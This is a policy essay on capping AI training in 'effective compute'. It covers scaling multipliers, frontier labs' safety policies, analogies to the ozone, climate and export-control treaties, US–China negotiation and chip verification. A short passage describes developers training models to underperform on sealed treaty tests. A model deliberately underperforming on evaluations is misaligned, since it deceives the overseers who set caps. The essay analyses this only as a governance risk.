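A treaty body could replace the table of single factors with a table of tested combinations. Five techniques have 32 combinations, and each combination needs a curve across several scales. Testing them would take most of the work that the performance method requires, and the body would still rely on the developer's description of her recipe.

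### When a recent reference helps

A reference recipe works well when its curve runs parallel to those of developers' recipes. Gundlach and colleagues found that even a transformer from 2017 has a nearly parallel curve. When they put four old components back into their modern transformer, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, so a tenfold margin would still be 9.1-fold. Many innovations since 2017 seem to shift the curve without changing its slope, so a treaty that used a modern dense transformer as its reference would avoid most of the trouble with LSTMs.

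Mixture of experts, now a dominant design for large models, may be an exception. It divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each unit of text to only a few of them, so most of the model's parameters are unused for any given unit. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to measure how many times more compute a dense model, which uses all its parameters, needs to match one with experts. The ratio rose with the size of the training run, following a power law, and they predicted that it would exceed 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a well-chosen design.

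One test of the prediction used a model that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion at a time. Trained on a trillion tokens, it did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same text. The comparison was at around 10^22 FLOP, far above anything in the LSTM experiments, so it deserves more weight.

Forethought uses this result, along with another study that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, to argue that the constant factor of 2 is wrong. A commenter under *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reads a third set of experiments as showing a 3-fold gain when one expert in eight is active and a 6-fold gain when one in 32 is. The commenter suggests that many comparisons find smaller gains because a model with experts needs several times as much text per active parameter as a dense one to use compute best, so a study that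 trains both on the same amount won't show the full difference. Gundlach and colleagues call their factor of 2 a conservative bound and acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may depend on scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a constant factor by working out when adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent.

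If Tian and colleagues are right, a dense reference would already be out of date. Suppose the gain from experts were 10-fold at the cap and 15-fold at a danger level ten times higher. The tenfold margin would then be only 6.7-fold in raw FLOP. A reference recipe with experts would remove that loss, provided it also specified how the number of experts grows with the model.

Developers also differ in how much compute they need for a given capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that proprietary technology makes a difference of up to 61-fold. The performance method can handle a constant difference of that size, but a margin has to allow for the developer with the steepest curve, whose recipe may be secret.

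Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. Forethought suspects that it works badly or not at all below a certain model size, because training can reward a model only if it already solves some problems. If that is right, the gain from reasoning training grows with scale too. Forethought knows of no study that measures this gain as a function of compute. A reference curve based on loss before post-training would leave it out.

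To test whether its reference is still good enough, the treaty body could train the reference and a current recipe at, say, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and calculate the multiplier at each. If the multiplier stayed the same across these scales, the body could keep the reference, even if the multiplier were large. If the multiplier rose with scale, the body could switch to the newer recipe and restate the cap and the danger level on the new curve.

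### Above the largest permitted run

That test stops at the cap. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP and danger begins at 10^26, both in reference units, the whole margin lies on a stretch of the reference curve that nobody is allowed to measure. Exempting the treaty body would mean building the model that the treaty exists to prevent. A more efficient recipe would reach the same capability with less compute, but the model would be just as dangerous. Developers had trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP before any treaty, but they used their own recipes, so those models don't fill in the missing part of the reference curve.

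The body therefore has to extrapolate over two orders of magnitude, much less than the five in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and a small error in the slope would be tolerable. Suppose the dangerous loss is known and the fitted exponent of 0.093 puts it at 100 times the cap. The reference recipe would reach that loss at 66 times the cap if the true exponent above the cap were 10 per cent higher, and at 167 times if it were 10 per cent lower.

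A change in the shape of the curve would be worse. In the formula for the two splitting rules, the newer rule's advantage falls from 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP to almost nothing at 10^19, then rises to 130 at 10^26. A researcher who stopped at 10^19 would have concluded that the choice of rule mattered less and less as compute grew.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better. Under a cap, developers would have little reason to keep such an algorithm, which makes its discovery less likely. If someone found one anyway, its multiplier would be less than 1 in every test below the cap, and its benefit would first appear in a run that illegally exceeded the cap.

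## Have rules been written in effective compute or in similar weighted units?

Three AI companies have written effective compute into their safety policies. Governments have not, but they have set limits on weighted totals of ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gases and exported computers, with each item counted at an agreed rate. The companies tested their models and compared the results with a baseline, as in the performance method, while the governments multiplied declared quantities by published weights, which is closer to the coefficient method.

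### When a company has to test again

A company's safety policy lists capabilities the company considers dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it wants in place before a model has them. Thorough testing can take a month, so the company needs a rule for when to repeat it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) chose to repeat testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024.

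| Policy | Test again after this rise in effective compute | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | 4 times | 6 months of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods |
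| Anthropic, July 2026 | No figure | A risk report every 3 to 6 months |

Anthropic later estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles in a little over two months, quadruples in almost five, and grows sixfold in about six.

None of these triggers prohibited training. Even if a model had a hundred times the effective compute of its predecessor, the company could continue as long as the tests found nothing alarming or the right safeguards were ready. An error in the effective compute estimate therefore only meant that a test happened too early or too late.

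The companies disclosed little about how they measured effective compute. Anthropic's first policy defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning, and proposed to track it through a measure such as loss on a test text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defined a K-fold increase as the improvement that the baseline model would get from K times as much training compute. The company planned to measure this on a weighted mix of data sets related to the dangers, such as coding and science. It called the method "an open research question" and reserved the right to replace the metric.

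The 2024 policy doesn't name the baseline model, the data sets or their weights, so an outsider couldn't have reproduced any figure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave a trigger but no method.

Anthropic also left post-training out of the measurement. It counted six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds as a separate trigger, because it had no metric for their effect. A few months of such work might raise effective compute very little or, as with the first reasoning models, about tenfold.

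### A margin of six

The 2023 policy also contained a safety margin stated in effective compute, which makes it the closest precedent for the kind of margin a treaty would need. Anthropic intended its tests to warn at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It called this gap a buffer and deliberately made it larger than the fourfold interval between tests.

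Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes. The next test is due at 396 units, where the model fails and training stops. In this worst case, a factor of 1.5 remains before the danger level, and it has to cover any training that continues while the tests run.

The scheme works only if the warning comes at a sixth of the danger level. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. It couldn't confidently predict the distance with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

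Anthropic's 2024 policy replaced the sixfold requirement with informal forecasts of how further training and better techniques would change the test results. Anthropic explained in its list of changes that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's experience is fairly discouraging for a treaty. It had full access to its own models, data and recipe, and no rival government was trying to mislead it, yet it couldn't vouch for a sixfold margin. Treaty drafters have tenfold or hundredfold margins in mind. However, the difficulty was mostly in finding the danger level, which a margin in raw FLOP also requires.

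### Two rules that could stop training

The 2024 policy included two provisions that went beyond testing. One let the officer in charge of the policy limit a model's further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if the model turned out to be just below a danger threshold. The limit would have been a temporary cap in effective compute, set for one model at a time and kept until stronger safeguards were ready.

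The other provision was mandatory. Once one model required stronger security against theft, Anthropic would not train another of "comparable or greater capabilities" until that security was in place. It defined comparable as "1x or more" in effective compute, and promised to monitor models during pre-training and pause training if they reached that level.

A limit at 1x is easier to apply than a limit at 4x, because Anthropic only has to know whether the new model does better than an existing one on the chosen tests. A treaty body needs only the same comparison to enforce a cap, once it has trained its reference recipe at that level. But Anthropic could lift its limit by improving its security, which would not satisfy a treaty meant to keep such models from existing. In 2026 the company reported that it had activated the stronger safeguards in May 2025.

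### Thirty-five times a year

Anthropic's 2024 policy also used effective compute to define a danger, AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. The speed-up would count as dramatic if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was expected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

The average was the product of three yearly factors: 4.2 for growth in training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms, and 3 for improvements after training. That comes to about 35-fold a year. Over two years it is 35 squared, or 1,225, which the policy rounds to about 1,000.

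The 2.8 comes from the regression on loss, which has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. Anthropic described the 3 as an informal estimate. With the other two factors unchanged, the ends of the interval give yearly growth of 23-fold and 79-fold. The threshold is the square of yearly growth, so it could be from about 500 to 6,300. If the true average was 79-fold, the threshold would be too low, because a 1,000-fold year would represent about 19 months of normal progress.

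Squaring exaggerates the uncertainty. Anthropic wanted to detect a doubling of the pace, and on a logarithmic scale 500 and 6,300 differ by 40 per cent. Still, a company deciding whether a particular year counted as a doubling would want to know which figure to use, and "the world's most capable model" would often belong to a competitor that keeps its training methods secret.

### What the later versions kept

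Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger, the 1x rule and the 1,000-fold threshold. It separated the 1,000-fold threshold from a less demanding one, the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher, and required any model that crossed the 1,000-fold threshold to be secured against theft by state-level attackers.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy from scratch and removed the fourfold trigger. It now promises a risk report every three to six months, with an additional analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy gives no figure for "significantly".

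Anthropic (2026) gave general reasons for the rewrite, but none specifically for dropping the effective-compute trigger. It said that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies ended. The company added that governments had moved slowly and that it couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone.

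Anthropic removed the number from its research threshold more gradually. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and left out the 35-fold estimate. Readers pointed out that this description could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, the company clarified that it meant capabilities.

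By July, the baseline had changed too. To meet the threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the acceleration. In a footnote's example, a 3-fold rise in compute and a 3-fold gain in algorithms make a 9-fold "effective scaleup", so doubled progress would be 81-fold. These numbers are only illustrative, but 81 is far below 1,000. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

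OpenAI and Google DeepMind had dropped their compute triggers earlier. Under its April 2025 revision, OpenAI chose what to test mainly by what it planned to deploy, but also included agents used only inside the company if they were a large enough advance. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind promised regular tests with an alert threshold, to give warning before a model could become dangerous between rounds. All three companies tried effective compute as a trigger and then moved to rules that don't need it.

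### Ozone: weights for known chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly refrigerants, solvents and the halons used in fire extinguishers. Some do much more damage per tonne than others, so the treaty gives each an ozone-depleting potential. This is the amount of ozone that a tonne of the chemical destroys, relative to a tonne of CFC-11, a common refrigerant. CFC-11 therefore has a weight of 1 and serves the same purpose as the reference recipe in effective compute.

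Under Article 3, a country works out its production for each group of chemicals as

weighted production = Σ (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

A country weights its imports and exports in the same way, and its consumption is production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, with a weight of 1.0, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8. Its weighted production is 1,400 tonnes. If the treaty requires a cut by half, the country can still make 700 weighted tonnes, which could be 700 tonnes of CFC-12, 875 tonnes of CFC-113, or a mixture of the two. It can't use this allowance for halons, which belong to another group with a separate limit.

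Negotiators wrote the weights into an annex, with a note that they were estimates and would be revised periodically. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and the member states may then adjust the weights. If the states can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An adjustment binds every member about six months after notice goes out, without ratification.

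States have used this procedure many times to tighten the limits, but they have been slow to change the weights. Halon-1301 still has a weight of 10 in the annex, although the 2010 scientific assessment put it at about 16. The error does little harm because halons have their own limit, and because states later phased out production for almost all uses, and the weight doesn't matter once the limit is zero. A compute cap that permits training below the danger level would never reach a limit of zero, so errors in its weights would continue to matter.

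### Greenhouse gases: a weight that depends on a horizon

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 put six kinds of greenhouse gas into one total, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The weight of each gas is its global warming potential:

GWP(H) = warming effect of one tonne of the gas over H years / warming effect of one tonne of carbon dioxide over H years

Each gas's effect is the extra heat it traps, added up year by year as the gas disappears from the air. Methane traps a lot of heat but mostly breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Methane's weight therefore depends heavily on H. The 1995 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave methane a weight of 56 over 20 years, 21 over 100 years, and 6.5 over 500 years.

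A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane would have a weighted total of 142 million tonnes with the 100-year weight and 212 million with the 20-year weight. Scientists can calculate both weights, but physics doesn't determine which horizon to use. States chose 100 years in a decision at the same conference that adopted the protocol.

Choosing a time horizon for methane's weight is much like choosing a performance measure for effective compute. Methane's 20-year weight is 2.7 times its 100-year weight, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain from reasoning was four times as large on one benchmark as on another. States settled on a time horizon in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol despite that difference and built a working accounting system on it, so a weight doesn't have to be uniquely correct to be usable in a treaty.

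Kyoto also had a rule for revising the values. The scientific panel proposed new ones and the member states decided whether to adopt them, but under Article 5 a new value applied only to commitment periods that states agreed on afterwards. Methane counted as 21 throughout the first period, from 2008 to 2012, so governments could plan for those five years with a fixed value. It counted as 25 in the second period, which raises the total in the example from 142 to 150 million tonnes.

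A compute treaty could copy the rule, but doing so would be dangerous. If a technique turned out to be worth three times its listed factor just after a five-year period began, developers could use it at the old factor until the period ended, cutting a tenfold margin to about 3.3.

### Computers: two formulas in fifteen years

During the Cold War and after it, Western governments controlled the export of fast computers, which are useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. They needed one number for machines of very different designs. From the early 1990s they used composite theoretical performance, or CTP, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. For a single processor, in simplified form, it was

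CTP = R × (1/3 + L/96)

where R is the calculating rate and L is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A 64-bit processor had a weight of 1 and a 32-bit one a weight of 2/3. In a machine whose processors shared memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75 per cent. Four 64-bit processors rated at 1,000 each therefore came to 3,250, not 4,000. (The 75 per cent allowed for the fact that processors working together get in each other's way, a bit like the components in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.)

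In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance, or APP, after the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the change. This is a group of about forty states that coordinates export controls by consensus and leaves each member to write them into its own law. The new formula was

APP = Σ (W × peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second)

where W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. The first limit was 0.75. A machine with a peak of 2 trillion operations per second scored 0.6 with ordinary processors and 1.8 with vector processors, so only the second was above the limit. Nobody had to run the machine, since the score followed from the manufacturer's specifications.

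There was no fixed conversion between the two units. In the American rules, one limit went from 190,000 in the old unit to 0.75 in the new one, and a computer could be controlled under one formula but not the other. Governments therefore reset the limit when they changed the unit. After that, they mostly kept the weights the same and raised the limit as ordinary computers became faster. It had reached 29 by 2018.

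Export controls are meant to keep the best computers from certain buyers, so governments can raise the limit once fast computers are widely available. An AI cap in raw FLOP would instead have to come down as training methods improved.

APP also became outdated in a way that changing the limit couldn't fix. It counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited the weapons simulations its designers were worried about, but developers train AI largely with shorter numbers. APP therefore misses most of what makes an H100 useful for AI. The chip can do nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second in the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on, but fewer than 70 trillion 64-bit ones.

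### Where the comparison fails

A training technique's multiplier changes with the size of the run, the rest of the training recipe and the test used to measure it. By contrast, a tonne of CFC-12 destroys about the same amount of ozone whoever makes it, and a processor's peak rate is the same in any laboratory.

Errors also compound in the coefficient method, because it multiplies its factors, whereas ozone and climate totals are sums. If every weight in a sum is 10 per cent too low, the total is 10 per cent too low, but five factors that are each 10 per cent too low give a product that is 41 per cent too low. Leaving one minor gas out of a national inventory omits only that gas's contribution, but leaving out a technique worth a factor of three makes the estimate for the whole run a third of what it should be.

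The environmental treaties were also less exposed to errors in their weights, because they mostly set limits as percentages of a country's own past emissions or production. If a country cuts all its greenhouse gases by 8 per cent, its total falls by 8 per cent whatever the weight of methane, so an error in the weights matters only when the mix changes. A compute cap has no such baseline. Its safety margin is the distance to a danger level that is the same for everybody, so an error in the multiplier directly changes the margin. Climate damage also builds up over decades from every country's emissions, so a few badly counted tonnes make little difference, whereas a single badly counted training run might produce the model that the treaty was meant to prevent.

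All these systems have trouble with items that aren't on their lists. A new ozone-depleting chemical isn't counted under the Montreal Protocol until states add it by amendment, as they did with carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform in 1990, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. A new industrial chemical needs factories and customers before it does much harm, which gives negotiators some years to react. But a developer can adopt a new training technique within weeks, and may be the only one who knows about it.

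Secrecy is probably the biggest difference. A chemist can identify a gas from a sample, and computer makers advertise their machines' peak rates. Inspectors using the coefficient method would need technical details of an AI company's models and training methods, and training recipes are among the company's most closely guarded secrets. Even Anthropic, which promises in its current policy to keep redactions to a minimum, may remove such details from public risk reports.

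## Could states agree on a reference recipe and a test?

The performance method gets round part of the secrecy problem, because the only recipe anyone has to publish is the reference recipe, and states could pick one that is already public. They would still have a lot to settle before two governments could arrive at the same figure for the same model:

- the reference recipe, including the text it trains on
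- the performance measure, which could be loss, one benchmark or a weighted basket
- the test conditions, meaning prompts, tools, thinking time, and how far over the limit a result must be before it is a breach
- who trains the reference models, and on whose chips
- who writes the test questions and who keeps them
- who decides a dispute, and which rule applies in the meantime
- when the recipe and the test may change, and who has to consent

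If the cap were set in raw FLOP, negotiators would still have to agree on how to count it. *Training Compute Thresholds* notes that no standard method exists for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler weren't very worried about this, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, and small differences in counting hardly matter at that pace. Under a cap that growth would stop, so a 20 per cent discrepancy would continue to matter. Heim and Koessler would also count only pre-training, partly because other developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, whereas the EU's AI Act suggests adding fine-tuning to the total.

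### Two states under one cap

The choice between raw and effective compute probably divides states more than anything on that list. Suppose that, at every scale, State A's developers have recipes twice as efficient as the reference, and State B's have recipes six times as efficient. Suppose also that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP for the reference recipe, and that the cap is 10^25 FLOP.

| | State A (multiplier 2) | State B (multiplier 6) |
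|---|---|---|
| **Cap in raw FLOP:** largest run | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Effective compute of that run | 2×10^25 | 6×10^25 |
| Remaining margin | 5 | 1.7 |
| **Cap in effective compute:** largest run in raw FLOP | 5×10^24 | 1.7×10^24 |
| Effective compute of that run | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Remaining margin | 10 | 10 |

Under the raw cap, State B can build models with three times the effective compute of State A's, and its lead grows if its recipes improve faster than State A's. Under the effective cap, State B's allowance in raw FLOP is a third of State A's, and the best models in both states get the same score on the chosen test. State B still has an advantage, because it can train an equally good model with a third of the compute.

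A raw cap of 1.7×10^24 FLOP for everyone would also give State B a margin of 10. Compared with the effective cap, State B's developers would have the same allowance and State A's would have a third as much, with a margin of 30. For State B, the only difference between the two caps is that the effective cap lets State A train with three times as much compute and catch up. State B has no reason to offer that unless State A refuses to sign otherwise. State A has good reason to refuse, because the raw cap would leave it behind for as long as State B had the better recipes.

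In practice, multipliers vary by developer rather than by state. The performance method can handle this because inspectors test each model separately. Governments would probably still think in national terms, and it isn't obvious whether America's multiplier would be the 2 or the 6. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Part of that advantage is in chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But developers who are short of chips have a strong incentive to make their recipes efficient, and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that they can.

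A cap that both countries can reach removes much of the value of having more chips, at least for the largest training runs. An effective-compute cap also removes the performance lead that better recipes would give, whichever country has them.

### What each delegation would ask for

If the treaty uses a single test, the choice of reference recipe doesn't favour either state. It determines the highest permitted score, which is the same for both, so an argument about the recipe is an argument about how strict the cap should be, which delegations could easily miss. Suppose one proposes replacing the reference with a modern recipe that is three times as efficient, while leaving the cap at 10^25 FLOP. At the cap, the new reference reaches the score that the old one reached at 3×10^25, so the tenfold margin falls to 3.3 although the number in the treaty hasn't changed. Recording the permitted score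 next to the FLOP figure would prevent this.

If the test is a basket of tests, the reference recipe's training text can favour one side. Suppose half the tests are in English and half in Chinese, and the reference models have read almost nothing but English. They will do badly on the Chinese tests, so a model trained on plenty of Chinese text will look very strong by comparison. If its effective compute is 5×10^24 on the English tests and 4×10^25 on the Chinese ones, the average in orders of magnitude is 1.4×10^25, which breaks the cap. With a reference trained on both languages, the Chinese figure might be only 10^25, which would bring the average down to 7×10^24, under the cap. China would want more Chinese text in the reference, and so would any other country whose developers train on a lot of it.

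Each delegation would want tests on which its own models do badly, because a high score is a liability under a cap. Claude models are relatively strong at fixing software, and some of Google's Gemini models are relatively strong at working out where photographs were taken. A delegation that listened to Anthropic would therefore want more weight on the photograph tests, while one that listened to Google would want more on the software tests. Both companies are American, so the US government would have to settle that disagreement before negotiating with China.

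If each state can veto tests, it will veto those for skills in which its models lead, and the remaining tests will mostly measure skills that neither state's models are good at. This is dangerous because a skill in which one state leads could well be the one to worry about. A better rule would let each state nominate a fixed number of tests that the other can't veto. Each would then nominate tests of its rival's strengths, so the final set of tests would cover the strengths of both.

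States with many chips and states with few would want different limits on how much inference compute a model can use during the test. If the limit is low, the model scores lower and its developer can train it further. A state with plenty of chips can then give the finished model much more inference compute in actual use, which a state with few chips can do less often. The United States would therefore gain more from a low limit, and China would have reason to ask for a high one.

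Neither government could safely hold all the test questions, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to get them wrong. Each state could write half and seal them until the test. Inspectors could then compare a model's scores on the two halves and ask for an explanation if it did much worse on its own government's questions. But outsiders can't check sealed questions for mistakes like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

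Disputes are harder to settle with two great powers than with many states. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote works because no single country can block a change, but a compute treaty would be worth little if China or the United States lost a vote and left. Both would probably insist on a veto, so it matters which rule applies during a dispute. Under the thirty-day rule in MIRI's draft, the old threshold returns if the council doesn't approve an emergency change. That favours whichever state prefers the old threshold, because it only has to wait.

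### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three visits a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), writing for the military strategy website War on the Rocks, points out that both numbers were political judgements rather than figures from technical experts. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty to accept, given that every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed to produce a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

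A limit in effective compute would need at least one number of this kind, which is how far over the cap a model must measure to count as a violation. Suppose the test has a standard error of a factor of 1.4, which is realistic for a benchmark with about 100 questions. If the treaty body wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accusing a developer who is exactly at the cap, it should act only when a model measures above 1.7×10^25. If it wants at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a model that is over the cap, it should reject anything above 5.7×10^24. Those thresholds differ by a factor of three, as much as the recipes of State A and State B. Choosing between them requires a judgement about which mistake is worse, which a statistician can't calculate. A longer test would bring the thresholds closer together, but only by reducing random error.

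The 1963 outcome also suggests that governments unable to agree on a recipe and a test could sign the part that is easier to check, a limit in raw FLOP, and leave improvements in recipes outside the treaty. Daley analyses a model agreement of roughly this type. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of computation, and a jointly governed technical secretariat would compare records from the chips with other monitoring. This agreement is weaker than a cap because a declared and monitored run could be any size. Daley acknowledges that more efficient algorithms change what a run within the rules can produce.

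### Why agreement might be possible

States could agree most easily on a treaty that required them to reveal very little. It could adopt a recent public recipe and a public collection of text, like those in Patel and Han's experiments, so neither state would have to disclose anything of its own. A technical body would train the reference model once at the cap, test it and publish the score.

Either state could then repeat the run. By Scher and colleagues' figures for sixteen H100 chips, 1,600 would cost about $50 million, a small sum for a government. If they worked together as efficiently as sixteen do, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in a week and 10^25 in ten weeks. A state that suspected the body of training the reference badly (which would make the cap too strict) or of quietly improving it (which would make it too loose) could check for itself. This requires much less trust than most arms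 control does.

States could also fix the basket for a set period, such as five years, much as they fixed methane's weight for Kyoto's first period. The basket wouldn't have to be the best possible one, only one that both sides accept. Fixing a test for that long is also safer than fixing a table of factors, because a new technique that improves a model's answers raises its score immediately, even if nobody has listed the technique.

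Uncertainty about the future might also help states agree. Daley thinks the United States and China are most likely to accept mutual warning when neither can be sure that a temporary lead will last. The same reasoning applies to the choice of unit. State B has the better recipes today but may not in three years, and an effective-compute cap would protect it if State A overtook it.

### Why it might not be

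That argument depends on the leader having some doubt about its lead. Daley concedes that a state with a large enough permanent lead in AI would have no incentive to join even a system of warnings. A cap that cancels the benefit of better recipes would require much more of the leader than joining such a system. VOA reports that President Trump has made clear he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China.

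Secrecy would also make it hard for each state to trust the other. Suppose the treaty used the coefficient method and State B declared a multiplier of 3 instead of 6. Its allowance would double to 3.3×10^24 FLOP, its best models would have an effective compute of 2×10^25, and the margin would halve from 10 to 5. State A could gain just as much by declaring a multiplier of 1. Each state has a reason to understate its multiplier and to suspect the other of doing the same, and neither can prove its honesty without showing its recipes. Under the performance method nobody declares a multiplier, but a developer gains in the same way if its model does worse on the test than it could.

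Revisions may be an even bigger obstacle. When states first sign, they don't know exactly how their future models will do on each test, which makes it easier to accept a compromise. By the first revision they will have years of results, and each will know how much compute it would gain or lose from every proposed change. They will also have respectable arguments for whatever changes they want. Heim and Koessler point out that there can be good reasons to raise a compute threshold, such as research showing that models above it pose little risk. A state that wanted a looser cap could argue this in good faith, or argue that society had become better at withstanding attacks that use AI.

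A state could refuse to revise the test, but a test whose questions have leaked gets worse every year. The treaty could reduce this problem by having the technical body write new questions to the same specification, so that states would need to renegotiate only to change the skills tested. This might work for mathematics, but it is less clear how it would work for AI research, where the skills that matter change along with the field.

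### Where US–China talks stand

As of late November 2026, the US and China had agreed to talk about AI but were not publicly negotiating a cap. In September they held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

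The US and Chinese announcements of their AI dialogue say almost the same thing but give it different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), using that name because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. Diplomats can often get past a disagreement by letting each side use its own wording, but that wouldn't work for a reference recipe, because two governments with different learning rates in their texts would train two different models.

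Neither passage mentions a limit on training compute or a unit for one. The official Chinese account of the next meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, doesn't either. That account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The VOA article also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

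Nine days before the meeting, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the nearest thing to a shared test. Officials who compare methods would at least learn which benchmarks the other side takes seriously, which a treaty body would need to know. But exchanging methods doesn't commit either country to using the same test, let alone to stopping at a particular score.

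Disputes over chips have continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China may not want to accept a common limit on training under a compute treaty while the United States also restricts China's access to chips, and a joint technical body would need chips that both governments allowed it to use.

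Even the incident channel needs a threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

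## Could inspectors verify a limit in effective compute?

Inspectors enforcing a limit in effective compute would have to do most of what enforcing a limit in raw FLOP requires, because they can't test a model they don't know about. They would also need evidence about the model's performance or training recipe.

### Counting the FLOP

To check a limit in raw FLOP, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into bringing new chips under monitoring, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules. New chips are manageable because very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Monitored chips are also manageable because inspectors can cut the power to a site as a last resort. Verification is weakest for undeclared chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the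 world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. The ones a treaty most needs are the least ready. Inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records, power meters and site visits. Software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power and network use has reached 95 per cent accuracy with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. Tamper-resistant FLOP counters inside the chips don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips.

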